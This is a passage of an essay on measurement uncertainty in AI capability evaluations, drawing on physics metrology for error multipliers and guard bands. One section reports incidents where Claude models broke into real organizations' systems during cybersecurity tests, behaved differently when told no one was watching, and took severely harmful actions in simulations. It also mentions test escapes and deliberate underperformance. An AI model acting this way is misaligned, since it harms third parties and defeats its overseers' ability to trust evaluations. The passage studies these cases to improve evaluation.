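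Adjusting instruments until they agree does not remove an error they all share. Dixson and colleagues describe how chip-industry suppliers correct each microscope until all of them give the same result. Adding the same constant to every correction would change that result but leave the agreement just as good.

The methods also do poorly when most laboratories are wrong and a few are right. Taylor showed in his work on the constants that this is not rare, and he and *Review of Particle Physics* both conclude that the choice of data matters more than the choice of formula. Particle physicists have an easier task because their random errors are often at least as large as their systematic ones. A wider interval can then make up for a modest hidden bias, but the average will still be wrong if most of the results are biased.

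### METR's re-estimates of January 2026

The closest thing to a repeat measurement in AI evaluation comes from METR itself. In January 2026, METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models with a revised set of tasks and new software for running them, and published both the old and new values for seven of them. Comparing the two sets shows whether they differ by more than the published intervals allow.

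The calculation works on logarithms, as in the budget for Claude Opus 4.6. For GPT-4 1106, a version of GPT-4 from late 2023, the old estimate was 8.5 minutes, with a 95% interval from 4.0 to 16.1. The new one was 3.6 minutes, with an interval from 1.6 to 7.5. Dividing the log width of each interval by 3.92 gives standard uncertainties of 0.36 and 0.39. The estimates differ by ln(8.5/3.6) = 0.86, so

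*z* = 0.86/√(0.36² + 0.39²) = 1.6.

| Model | Old estimate (minutes) | New estimate (minutes) | *z* if independent | *z* allowing for shared tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44 to 144) | 101 (58 to 170) | 0.4 | 0.8 |
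| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 (32 to 106) | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 (1.6 to 7.5) | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4 0314 | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) | 0.8 | 1.8 |

Only GPT-4 1106 has a new estimate outside its old interval. If the old and new estimates were independent, the root mean square of *z* should be about 1. It is 0.8, which would suggest that METR's intervals are, if anything, slightly too wide.

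But the estimates share most of their tasks. METR removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and added 73, so 155 appear in both sets. If those 155 happen to be unrepresentative, the resulting error affects both estimates in the same way and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. METR's intervals describe how much an estimate might change with an entirely new set of tasks, so they are too wide for this comparison, as METR points out.

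A rough correction treats each time horizon as a simple average over tasks. Two averages over *n*₁ and *n*₂ tasks, with *m* in common, have a correlation of *m*/√(*n*₁*n*₂), which here is 155/√(170 × 228) = 0.79. Subtracting the corresponding covariance term from the variance of the difference gives the last column of the table. The typical *z* rises to 1.7, and the *z* for GPT-4 1106 rises to 3.5. But METR also revised 53 tasks. If none of those count as shared, the correlation is 0.52 and the typical *z* is 1.2.

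Whether METR's intervals are wide enough thus depends on how similar a revised task is to the original. A formal test would not settle this, because the same new tasks affected all seven estimates, so the changes are not independent. The estimates rose for all five newer models and fell for both versions of GPT-4, which shortened the estimated doubling time of time horizons since 2023 from 165 to 131 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and accepts that this slightly changes the quantity it estimates. Some of the differences in the table may therefore come from a change in the measurand rather than from error.

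This comparison would miss other errors because both sets of estimates share them. Both relied on METR's task-writing standards and, for most tasks, the same human times. The January estimates also contained the regularization mistake that METR corrected in March. The older estimates probably came from the same fitting software, in which case the mistake shifted both sets in the same direction. In a stronger test, another organization would write its own tasks, time its own professionals and fit its own curve.

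### Two software platforms

METR also measured the effect of changing only the software. It had run its earlier tests on its own platform, Vivaria, and was moving to Inspect, which Britain's AI Security Institute developed. It ran five models on the original tasks using both platforms.

| Model | Vivaria (minutes) | Inspect (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 59 |
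| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

The typical difference between the platforms is 0.25 on the logarithmic scale. If both platforms contribute equally, each has a standard uncertainty of 0.25/√2 = 0.18, or about 18%. This is close to the entries for noisy task lengths and baseline conventions in the Opus 4.6 budget. It is an upper limit for the platform's own effect, because the difference also includes chance variation between attempts, which METR's published intervals already cover.

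METR compared success rates task by task and found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on Vivaria than on Inspect. It suspected that Vivaria's scaffold brought out slightly more of their ability. On the new tasks, however, o3 scored 116 minutes on Vivaria and 119 on Inspect, and two other models' scores differed by only a minute between the platforms. The choice of platform is therefore probably a small source of error for these models. The comparison cannot detect a weakness that both scaffolds share.

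### When several organizations test one model

An AI version of the tuna comparison would have several organizations measure the same capability of the same model. The government institutes of the International Network have held joint testing exercises, and outside evaluators often test models that the developer has also tested. Such tests can be used to estimate dark uncertainty only if each team works from the same definition of the measurand, states its uncertainty before seeing the others' results, and makes its own choices wherever that definition leaves room.

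Those choices can greatly affect a score. Suppose a developer had tested Devstral-2 with the scaffold that gave 63.5% and an outside evaluator with the one that gave 34.9%, each stating only the usual standard error of 2.1 points. Their results would differ by more than nine combined standard errors. A reader would know that at least one budget lacked an entry, and could probably identify the missing entry from the teams' records of their settings.

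Agreement between a developer and an outside evaluator is harder to interpret because their measurements can share the same errors. If both use the same benchmark, its faulty tasks, its grading rules and any overlap with the model's training data affect both scores. If both end the model's runs at a low token limit, both will underestimate the model. Matching scores are then evidence that both teams ran the test correctly, but not that the test measures the capability well.

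The comparison also loses its independence if a team keeps adjusting its setup until its scores match the developer's published ones. Comparing early results with those scores, as the International Network advises, is still a sensible way to catch a broken setup. Recording the score before any such adjustment would preserve an independent result.

### Changing the conditions on purpose

A single team can expose some hidden errors by changing its own procedure. For example, if the measurement model corrects properly for temperature, warming the laboratory should not change the result. Dixson and colleagues recommend such deliberate changes as a test of the model. The second rule in the Ottawa gravity experiment exposed an error this way.

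Youden developed a version for chemists, called a ruggedness test, that checks seven conditions in only eight runs. Each condition has two settings, such as the usual one (+) and a reasonable alternative (−). The table adapts his plan to an AI evaluation.

| Run | Prompt | Scaffold | Token limit | Computer | Provider | Grader | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | + | + | + | + | + | + |
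| 2 | + | + | − | + | − | − | − |
| 3 | + | − | + | − | + | − | − |
| 4 | + | − | − | − | − | + | + |
| 5 | − | + | + | − | − | + | − |
| 6 | − | + | − | − | + | − | + |
| 7 | − | − | + | + | − | − | + |
| 8 | − | − | − | + | + | + | − |

To find the effect of the prompt, the evaluators subtract the average score of runs 5 to 8 from that of runs 1 to 4. Each of the other six conditions appears twice in each setting within each group of four, so its effect cancels. The same method works for every column, and each of the seven comparisons uses all eight runs.

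Suppose all the runs use the same tasks and chance makes their scores vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, as it did for DeepSWE-preview. The estimate of each effect then has a standard error of 1.5 × √(1/4 + 1/4) = 1.1 points. If the evaluators instead used the eight runs for one normal run and seven that each changed one condition, the standard error would be 1.5 × √2 = 2.1 points.

The plan assumes that the effects are additive. If a new scaffold helps only when the token limit is high, part of that joint effect will appear under another heading. The evaluators also choose the conditions, so they may leave out the one that matters. They can detect an error without knowing its cause, though, as long as one of their changes affects it. A new provider, for example, might expose an unsuspected fault in how the old one ran the model.

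NIST's experiment on *G* included variations like these. With each of two sets of masses, one copper and one sapphire, the team measured the gravitational pull in two ways, by letting the balance twist freely and by holding it still with an electrical force. Letting the balance twist freely gave a higher value of *G*, by 57 parts per million with copper and 150 with sapphire.

Kumar compared two explanations. A calibration error would change every twisting force by the same percentage and so shift *G* equally for both materials. A small constant force that affected only one of the methods would matter more for sapphire, because the gravitational force on the lighter sapphire masses was less than half as strong. The constant force fits much better, with a χ² (the sum of squared misfits) of 1.1, compared with 12.1 for the calibration error; about 3 would be normal. The next team therefore knows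 what kind of effect to look for, though not what produces the force. With copper masses alone, Kumar could hardly have told the two explanations apart.

### Blind analysis

In a blind analysis, the true result is hidden from researchers until they have finished checking, so they can't stop early when it matches their expectations. The NIST team had hoped to reproduce the French value of *G*, and its leader, Stephan Schlamminger, worried that he might steer the result toward it. So a colleague, Patrick Abbott, subtracted a secret number from the weights of some of the masses and sealed the number in an envelope.

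Schlamminger planned to open the envelope in 2022 but called it off when he realized he had overlooked an effect of air pressure. He finally opened it at a conference in July 2024 and learned that his result did not match the French one, according to NIST. Without the secret number, he would have known throughout the experiment how close he was to the French result, and a match might have ended the search for errors early. Blinding cannot find an error by itself, and it did not protect the team's two further years of analysis between the opening of the envelope and publication.

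AI evaluators can hide information from themselves, though they rarely need a secret number to do it. A colleague could remove model names from transcripts before reviewers decide which tasks are faulty, and could mix in successful runs so that the reviewers don't look only for errors that lowered the score. The evaluators could also fix their rules for handling cheating and excluding tasks before they see how those rules affect the verdict. METR applied its standard rule to GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, but a team without such a rule could have chosen whichever of the three very different time horizons it expected.

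## Setting an allowance for errors nobody has listed

In 1995 physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, found that passing trains were changing the energy of their beams. The beams circulated in LEP, a 27 km ring near Geneva, where electrons and positrons collided to produce Z bosons. To measure the Z's mass, the physicists needed to know the beam energy to within about 1 MeV, or 20 parts per million. They measured it directly a few times a week and modelled how it changed in between. The model allowed for the temperature of the magnets, for tides in the ground, and for rainfall and the level of Lake Geneva, which slightly deform the ring.

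*The Influence of Train Leakage Currents on the LEP Dipole Field* (Bravin, Brun and colleagues, 1997) describes how trains disturbed the field in LEP's magnets, a source of error nobody had thought of. Until 1995 the physicists monitored the field only in a reference magnet on the surface. That year they also put probes in two of the tunnel magnets, where the field fluctuated and slowly rose for most of the day and was calm only between midnight and 4:30. The surface probes showed drifts about a tenth as large. The team offered a bottle of champagne for a good hint, and a man from Geneva's public utility won it by suggesting the trains. Recordings from the rails, the beam pipe and a magnet then showed spikes at the same moments, for example when the 16:50 express left for Paris.

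The French railway line out of Geneva runs on direct current. Up to a quarter of the current that should return along the rails leaks into the ground, and some of it reached the metal pipe that held LEP's beams. Each spike in this current strengthened the field of the surrounding magnets, which did not fall fully back afterwards. The beam energy rose by a few MeV over a typical ten-hour run, and *A newly observed effect affects the LEP beam energy* (Brun, Dehning and colleagues) gives a maximum of 12 MeV. The direct energy measurements usually came at the end of a run, after the field had risen, so repeating them would not have averaged the error away.

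Physicists later included the leakage currents in their energy model for 1993 to 1995, according to *Precise Determination of the Z Resonance Parameters at LEP*. *Polarization and Centre-of-mass Energy Calibration at FCC-ee* (2019) gives the final uncertainty in the Z mass as 2.1 MeV, which is less than the shift in beam energy that the trains alone could cause.

### Sealed tests with an internet connection

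AI evaluators made a comparable discovery in 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how three Claude models broke into the systems of real organizations during tests. In each test, the model had to find a piece of information hidden on another machine and was told it had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests. Neither company knew this until late July, when Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in response to OpenAI's report that its own models had escaped a test environment.

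In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic explains that its first search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff found these transcripts in August while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

The company also changed its interpretation. In July it mainly blamed the faulty setup, because the models had described their surroundings as simulated. By September it had concluded that the models tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real, and that it had relied too heavily on what they wrote about their own beliefs.

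In uncertainty-budget terms, everyone had set the input for internet access to zero with no uncertainty. An open connection could raise a model's score if the model finds help online, or lower it if the model spends hours attacking the wrong target. The incidents also showed that Anthropic's tests of model behaviour had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope. The company has since added one, and thinks its tests probably still have other gaps.

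CERN's physicists and Anthropic's evaluators could have asked how large omitted effects usually are in measurements like theirs, even though they could not have estimated the size of these particular ones beforehand.

### An uncertainty that is itself uncertain

The physicist Alexander Shlyakhter built a formula for this from old measurements and forecasts that could later be checked against true or better values. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, start with *x*, the error divided by the stated standard uncertainty. If the stated uncertainty is right and the errors are normal, *x* has a standard deviation of 1. If the true standard deviation is *t* times as large, an error of 2 stated standard deviations is only 2/*t* true standard deviations. With *t* = 2, errors larger than 2 stated standard deviations occur 32% of the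 time instead of 5%.

Nobody knows *t* for a particular measurement, so Shlyakhter gave it a probability distribution, the right half of a bell curve that starts at 1:

*f*(*t*) = (1/*u*) √(2/π) e^(−(*t* − 1)²/(2*u*²)) for *t* ≥ 1.

The parameter *u* sets how far *t* is likely to lie above 1. Hammitt and Shlyakhter interpret it loosely as the size of unsuspected errors relative to those the team has allowed for. The average of *t* is 1 + 0.8*u*. Each value of *t* gives a normal curve for *x*, and averaging these curves according to how likely each *t* is gives the compound distribution:

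*p*(*x*) = (1/√(2π)) ∫ (*f*(*t*)/*t*) e^(−*x*²/(2*t*²)) d*t*, from 1 to infinity.

When *u* is zero, *t* is always 1 and the curve is an ordinary normal distribution. Shlyakhter and his colleagues found that *u* is about 1 for physical and environmental measurements and about 3 for projections of population and energy use.

Physicists have a more general name, "errors on errors", for models that treat the stated uncertainty as an estimate with an error of its own. Another version leads to the Student-t distribution that Bailey fitted to his data. Suppose a stated uncertainty is only as reliable as a standard deviation calculated from ν + 1 readings. Then *x* follows a Student-t distribution with parameter ν, and the stated uncertainty is itself uncertain by a fraction *r* of about 1/√(2ν). Turning this around gives

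ν = 1/(2*r*²).

If teams know their own uncertainty only to within about 50%, ν is 2, the value Bailey found for nuclear physics. If they know it to within 22%, ν is 10, as it was for the national laboratories that compared physical standards. Ordinary doubt about the size of the error bar is therefore enough to produce heavy tails, even without gross carelessness.

| Distribution of errors | Beyond 2 stated deviations | Beyond 5 | Beyond 10 | Widening needed for 95% coverage |
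|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.6% | 0.00006% | practically zero | 1.0 |
| Compound, *u* = 1 | 25% | 1.8% | 0.02% | 2.0 |
| Compound, *u* = 3 | 47% | 15% | 2.6% | 4.1 |
| Student-t, ν = 10 | 7.3% | 0.05% | 0.0002% | 1.1 |
| Student-t, ν = 2 | 18% | 3.8% | 1.0% | 2.2 |

The distance that contains 95% of the errors is about 3.9 stated deviations for *u* = 1 and 8.1 for *u* = 3. The last column is this distance divided by 1.96, the corresponding value for a normal distribution.

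The two kinds of model nearly agree on how much to widen a 95% interval for physical measurements, but they differ on rare, very large errors. Far from the centre, the compound distribution falls roughly as e^(−*x*/*u*), much faster than the 1/*x*^ν of a Student-t. With *u* = 1, it gives a 0.02% chance of an error of more than 10 stated deviations. In Bailey's data, 0.3% of the pairs in medicine and 0.9% of those in nuclear physics disagree by more than 10. Disagreement between two results is not quite the same as error from a true value, but that can hardly explain a gap of this size. Shlyakhter's formula is therefore a reasonable guide to 95% intervals but a poor one to very large errors. Hammitt and Shlyakhter suggest testing other distributions, including some that allow for teams that overstate their uncertainty.

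### Multipliers from past disagreements

A simpler method needs no model. For each field, Bailey lists the normalized difference within which 95% of the pairs fall. Dividing it by 1.96 gives the factor by which teams in that field should have widened their 95% intervals, if the stated errors of both results in a typical pair are too small by the same factor.

| Record | 95% of pairs differ by less than | Multiplier |
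|---|---|---|
| Stable particles | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Medicine | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| All particle physics | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Nuclear physics | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Key comparisons | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| Physical constants | 7.2 | 3.7 |
| Between laboratories | 9.0 | 4.6 |

Key comparisons are the official exercises in which national laboratories check their measurement standards against one another. Bailey expected them to show the best accuracy anyone can reach, yet 6% of the pairs of results differ by more than five times their combined uncertainty. The comparisons include the chemical analyses on which even the leading laboratories did badly.

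Each multiplier is valid only for 95% intervals. Interpolating Bailey's figures for medicine gives a multiplier of about 2.5 for a 99% interval, compared with 1.8 for a 95% interval. For nuclear physics, the multiplier rises from 2.0 to about 3.7. At the 68% level, nuclear physicists hardly need to widen their intervals. A developer that wants 99% confidence in a verdict can't get it by combining a 95% multiplier with the usual coverage factor of 2.58.

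Many entries in an AI budget come from judgment, and Henrion and Fischhoff reviewed experiments that provide a separate record of errors in judgment. In those experiments, 20% to 45% of the true values fell outside people's 98% ranges. If the errors were normally distributed, the ranges would have to be 1.8 to 3.1 times as wide to contain 98% of the true values. These multipliers are similar to those for most of the sciences, which is some reassurance that the table does not merely reflect the habits of physicists.

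### How well the record transfers to AI

AI evaluators can't yet calculate their own multiplier, because other teams seldom repeat their measurements. They also lack the fast feedback that weather forecasters get. According to Hammitt and Shlyakhter, doctors estimate their patients' chances of survival fairly well, although they don't normally put numbers on them, whereas financial analysts greatly overestimate company earnings growth. Analysts also see how their forecasts turn out, so frequent feedback may not be enough.

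Better methods do not necessarily reduce the multiplier either. Shlyakhter and his colleagues compared nearly 400 American forecasts of energy use in 1990 with actual use. The forecasts from 1987 were generally more accurate than those from 1983, but the forecasters had also narrowed their ranges, and the distribution of errors relative to those ranges was the same. The forecasters had not said what probability their ranges carried. The researchers assumed 68%, and the record would look worse if the forecasters had meant more. AI evaluators who add tasks and narrow their intervals could likewise reduce their errors without reducing the multiplier.

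Unlike the quantities in Bailey's physics data, AI models can change their behavior in response to being tested. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 was more willing to admit that its actions might have caused harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. The company also rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. But the newer models did so only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so Anthropic is cautious about what they would do in a real system. A multiplier from physics does not cover this kind of error, so evaluators should state it as a separate scenario, as they should for deliberate underperformance.

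Physicists' stated uncertainties usually include the systematic errors they know about, while many AI evaluators report only sampling error. For the 400-task test in the template budget, sampling gives a standard error of 2.0 points. Multiplying that by 1.9 gives 3.8 points, less than the 4.0 points from the listed errors alone. The multiplier is meant for errors a team has not listed, so it can't replace the list.

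Medicine is a partial exception, which makes it an especially useful comparison. About 80% of Bailey's medical results compare the share of patients with some outcome in two groups, and he calculated their uncertainties from sampling error alone, as most benchmark reports do. The typical group had 100 patients. For larger tests, however, the same multiplier would be too small if unlisted error stayed the same while sampling error shrank. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and a score of 80%, which gives a standard error of 4.0 points. A multiplier of 1.8 raises it to 7.2, which implies √(7.2² − 4.0²) = 6 points of unlisted error. If a test with 4,000 tasks has the same 6 points of unlisted error, its sampling error of 0.6 points would need a multiplier of nearly 10.

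### Choosing a reference class

The choice of multiplier depends on which past measurements an evaluation most resembles. The table gives one set of matches.

| Evaluation | Closest record | Multiplier for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| One team compares two versions of a model on the same tasks | Stable particles | 1.3 |
| Pass rate on an established benchmark with automatic grading | Medicine, particle physics | 1.8 to 1.9 |
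| Several institutes test one model under an agreed procedure | Key comparisons | 2.9 |
| Each team chooses its own scaffold, tools and token limit | Between laboratories | 4.6 |
| Projection of future capability | Population and energy projections | 4.1 |

The first match is generous, because stable particles are easy to study and physicists have measured them many times, whereas two versions of a model may respond differently to the same scaffold. The fourth match is the most important for safety, because it covers most dangerous-capability evaluations of agents. An evaluator has to bring out a capability before scoring it, much as a chemist has to extract a pesticide before measuring it, and both results depend on many small choices that differ between teams. Devstral-2's scores with two scaffolds differed by more than nine combined standard errors, a gap that only 5% of Bailey's pairs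 of laboratories exceed.

A multiplier of 4.6 is probably too high for a team that has built a full budget, though. Bailey's laboratories ranged from national institutes to commercial firms, and many left out large effects they could have listed. In the 2008 study by Ellison and Mathieson, the scatter between laboratories was only 1.5 to 2 times the uncertainty built up from parts. METR's re-estimates of January 2026 also point to a lower figure. The typical difference was 1.2 to 1.7 times what the intervals implied after allowing for shared tasks, although the two sets of estimates may share other errors. A factor of about 2 fits this evidence best for an agent test with a careful budget, while 4.6 is a reasonable starting point for one that reports only sampling error.

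The physical constants are a poor match for any AI evaluation because their multiplier of 3.7 depends so heavily on the gravitational constant. The energy projections are a better match than they may seem, because METR's conclusion about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max relied on a forecast of how capable OpenAI's models would be months later. Forecasting technical progress is at least as hard as forecasting energy use.

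### What the multiplier should widen

METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is wide mainly because the test had too few long tasks, and the bootstrap already accounts for that. There is no reason to expect an unlisted error, such as a mistake in the fitting software, to be larger when the task sample is small. It is therefore more sensible to multiply only the part of the budget that doesn't come from sampling.

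On the logarithmic scale, the entries outside the bootstrap combine to 0.34. A multiplier of 1.9 raises this to 0.65. Adding in quadrature the sampling entries of 0.42 downward and 0.87 upward gives totals of 0.77 downward and 1.08 upward. With a coverage factor of 1.96, the interval around 6.8 hours runs from 1.5 to 57 hours.

| What the multiplier widens | Multiplier | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
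| Nothing | – | 2.4 to 42 |
| Entries outside the bootstrap | 1.9 | 1.5 to 57 |
| Entries outside the bootstrap | 4.6 | 0.3 to 230 |
| The whole budget | 1.9 | 0.9 to 220 |

Widening the whole uncertainty budget raises the upper limit to about 220 hours, nearly four times the limit from widening only the entries outside the bootstrap. Doing so treats METR's shortage of long tasks as evidence that it overlooked other errors. But if the tasks don't resemble the work that matters, that mismatch is itself an unlisted error, and it may not be proportional to the 0.34. None of these intervals includes the extra capability that a larger token budget might bring out.

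### Realistic or safe figures

Many metrologists would object to any such multiplier. JCGM argues in an annex for realistic uncertainties over "safe" ones. A developer that doubles every interval may hold back a harmless model, and readers who learn that teams pad their figures will start guessing how much to discount them. A standard multiplier also penalizes a team that has searched hard for errors as much as one that has not.

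The objection applies most to a margin chosen because it felt safe, and less to a multiplier based on how often a field's past intervals missed the true value. If 95% intervals in a field have contained the true value only 80% of the time, a realistic 95% interval is wider than the ones the field has been reporting. Careful teams can also justify a smaller multiplier by letting others repeat their measurements and showing that the results agree.

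Another reason the physicists who compiled the constants kept intervals narrow was to let disagreements show. Grégis traces this to their view of the work's purpose. Barry Taylor considered the recommended values the least important product of an adjustment, and compared them to a sharp cutting tool for specialists who know they may cut themselves. On this view, a scientific community approaches accuracy over decades by correcting its mistakes.

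Grégis accepts this for research in which nothing urgent depends on the last decimal, but not for someone who has to decide whether drinking water is toxic or whether an aircraft wing will hold. That person needs assurance now, and so does a developer about to release a model. Grégis adds that no statement of uncertainty can guarantee safety, and that people who must act also need other tools, such as risk management and quality control.

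Nor does a wider interval have to end the search for errors. Hammitt and Shlyakhter show that it often makes further measurement look more valuable. Suppose a company can release a product for a payoff of 1 − θ or withhold it for a payoff of 0. The net harm θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between −*s* and *s*, where *s* is greater than 1. Without more information the company should release, because the average payoff is 1. If it could learn θ exactly, it would withhold the product whenever θ exceeded 1, and would gain on average

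∫ (θ − 1)/(2*s*) dθ from 1 to *s* = (*s* − 1)²/(4*s*).

With *s* = 2 the information is worth 0.125, or an eighth of the expected payoff, and with *s* = 4 it is worth 0.56. A company that wrongly believes *s* is 1 will think further tests are worth nothing. This result depends on the payoffs. If the payoff from releasing the product is 1 − θ² instead, the value of information starts to fall once *s* exceeds √3, because withholding is then so often right that more information rarely changes the decision.

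A more radical alternative is to do without the number. In *Uncertainty*, Beauchemin and Staley (2026) argue that searching for errors makes a measurement useful to others even when the search doesn't produce a figure. Hippolyte Fizeau measured the speed of light in 1849 by shining a beam through a turning cogwheel to a distant mirror. He gave no uncertainty, but he varied the aperture, the speed of the wheel and other conditions, and averaged 28 repetitions. Alfred Cornu repeated the method in the 1870s and spent at least 75 pages on possible errors. He reported 300,400 ± 300 km/s, with the 300 reflecting the 0.1% precision he had aimed for. He never added up the sources of error, but argued that each was small enough to be consistent with that target.

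The argument fits much of what AI evaluators publish. A list of the prompts, scaffolds and token limits they tried tells readers more about where a result applies than a multiplier does. Yet Cornu's 75 careful pages did not prevent the usual failure of understating the uncertainty. His value is about 608 km/s above the modern one, or twice his stated uncertainty. Beauchemin and Staley also concede that a number allows much finer distinctions, which readers need when they compare a score with a danger threshold.

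Evaluators can satisfy most of these critics by reporting two intervals. The first comes from the budget, and other teams can use it to look for disagreements. Grégis proposes interpreting this kind of stated uncertainty as what the experimenter should believe if no unknown error remained. The second interval is widened to allow for unknown errors and is for people making decisions. Physicists already make a similar adjustment informally. In 2011 the OPERA experiment measured neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light, with a very small stated uncertainty. Many physicists, including members of the team, suspected an unknown error, and within a year they turned out to be right. They could discount the result because it contradicted a well-tested theory. No comparably well-tested theory predicts what an AI model should score, so readers of an evaluation need the allowance in writing.

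## Using the widened uncertainty in thresholds and safety cases

A developer that has widened its interval must still decide what to do when the interval approaches or crosses a danger threshold. Factories and regulators face the same decision when they check a product against a legal limit. JCGM has a separate guide on conformity assessment, which means deciding from a measurement whether an item meets a requirement.

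### Guard bands

The simplest rule is to accept any item whose measured value is within the limit. If the value is just inside the limit, the chance that the true value is outside it can be up to 50%. JCGM calls this rule simple acceptance, or shared risk, because the producer and the user share the consequences of mistakes. It works best when the measurement is precise. Regulators who used it to check measuring instruments also required an expanded uncertainty of no more than a third of the permitted error.

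A guard band is a margin between the limit and the highest measured value that the user will accept. For an upper limit *T*, the acceptance limit is

*A* = *T* − *w*, with *w* = *rU*,

where *U* is the expanded uncertainty, or two standard uncertainties. A common choice is *r* = 1. If the errors are normally distributed, an item measured exactly at *A* has a 2.3% chance of being over the limit, and items with lower values have a smaller chance.

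The guard band can also lie on the other side of the limit. Suppose police measure speeds with a radar that has a standard uncertainty of 2%, and the speed limit is 100 km/h. To be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, they should issue a ticket only if the measured speed is at least 100/(1 − 0.02 × 3.09), or about 107 km/h. A guard band above a danger threshold would give an AI developer the same benefit of the doubt as the driver, because the developer could release a model until someone showed that it was too capable. If the guard band is below the threshold, the developer has to show that the model is not too capable. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, and which side to use is a policy decision.

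The guide assumes that the laboratory has corrected every significant systematic effect it recognizes. It makes no allowance for unrecognized ones, so if the laboratory underestimates its uncertainty, the guard band is too narrow by the same factor.

### One threshold with two uncertainties

Suppose a developer's danger threshold is again a pass rate of 85% on a family of tasks, and a new model scores 75%. The template budget for such a test gave a standard uncertainty of 4.0 percentage points, twice the sampling error alone. The record of other sciences suggests doubling that to 8.0 points, even for a careful budget.

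| Uncertainty used | Standard uncertainty (points) | Guard band (points) | Highest acceptable score | Verdict on a score of 75% | Chance that the true rate is 85% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling error only | 2.0 | 4 | 81% | Below the threshold | Practically zero |
| Full budget | 4.0 | 8 | 77% | Below the threshold | 0.6% |
| Full budget, doubled | 8.0 | 16 | 69% | Not shown to be below | 11% |

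The verdict changes for every score between 69% and 77%. Doubling only the non-sampling entries gives nearly the same result, with a standard uncertainty of 7.3 points and an acceptance limit of about 70%. The model in the earlier example, which scored 80%, passes only if the developer counts nothing but sampling error.

The 2.3% figure for a model at the acceptance limit depends on errors being normally distributed. If the developer's stated uncertainties were only as reliable as those in nuclear physics, where errors follow a Student-t distribution with ν = 2, the chance would be about 9%. With Shlyakhter's distribution for physical measurements, it would be about 12%. Doubling the guard band would bring both figures back to between 2% and 3%.

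For a much smaller risk of 0.1%, the guard band must be 3.1 standard uncertainties under a normal distribution and about 22 under the Student-t distribution. At 4 points per standard uncertainty, the Student-t guard band is 89 points, which is more than the threshold itself, so no score would qualify. A pass rate can't really be wrong by that much, but the calculation shows that a wider margin helps little when the developer doesn't know the shape of the tails.

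The same change of verdict occurs with a real measurement. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer, has a risk tier for automated AI research. One way for a model to reach it is to succeed half the time at realistic machine-learning projects that take an expert eight hours or more. METR's time horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 2 hours 42 minutes, with an upper limit of 5 hours 50 minutes. If the time horizon is a fair measure of performance on such projects, the model is below the tier, because even the upper limit is under eight hours. Doubling the width of the interval on a logarithmic scale squares the ratio of the upper limit to the estimate, from 2.16 to 4.67. The upper limit becomes 12.6 hours, so the model may have reached the tier.

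METR's conclusion about this model would still hold, because METR used a threshold of 20 hours. Its deliberately high projection of 13 hours 25 minutes was below that threshold by a factor of 1.5, which is less than the factor of 2.16 in the original interval.

### The margins that rules and developers use

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, and to include a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must "be appropriate for the systemic risk" and allow for changes in the source of the risk (such as improvements in the model after the test), weaknesses in the assessment, and safeguards that may fail. The Code's examples of weaknesses in the assessment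 include inadequate elicitation and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments".

A developer could meet the last point by counting how often earlier intervals missed the true value and widening its own to match. But the Code gives no number or formula for the margin, and AI evaluators have almost no record yet of how often their intervals miss. Developers may also express a risk in words such as "moderate", which they cannot widen by a numerical factor. They must describe their margins in a report to the EU's AI Office before they put a model on the market, so the office will at least be able to compare them.

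A second margin applies to models that a developer considers no more dangerous than one it has already assessed, which are exempt from some duties, including outside testing. To qualify, a model must not score higher than the older one on relevant benchmarks, "within a negligible margin of error", and the developer must include a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors and other uncertainty. These two phrases are hard to reconcile. If two models get the same measured score, either is about equally likely to be the more capable one. If the difference between their scores has a standard error of 1.5 points and the developer applies the multiplier of 1.3 suggested earlier for such comparisons, a guard band would require the new model to score about 4 points lower, which a model exactly as capable as the old one would almost never do.

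In a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting asked the AI Office to publish continuing compliance guidance. That guidance would be a good place to set a default multiplier. METR's example framework repeats the Code's list of uncertainties and, like the Code, doesn't specify the size of the margin. It cites a numerical risk tolerance from another proposal, a chance of no more than 10% per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. That figure limits the risk but doesn't specify how far below a capability threshold a score should be.

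Developers have sometimes left a margin without quantifying it. According to METR, Anthropic (Claude Opus 4), OpenAI (ChatGPT Agent) and Google (Gemini 2.5 Deep Think) each decided as a precaution that their model might have reached a threshold for biological risk, and added safeguards. As a guard band requires, they acted before they had shown that the models were over the threshold.

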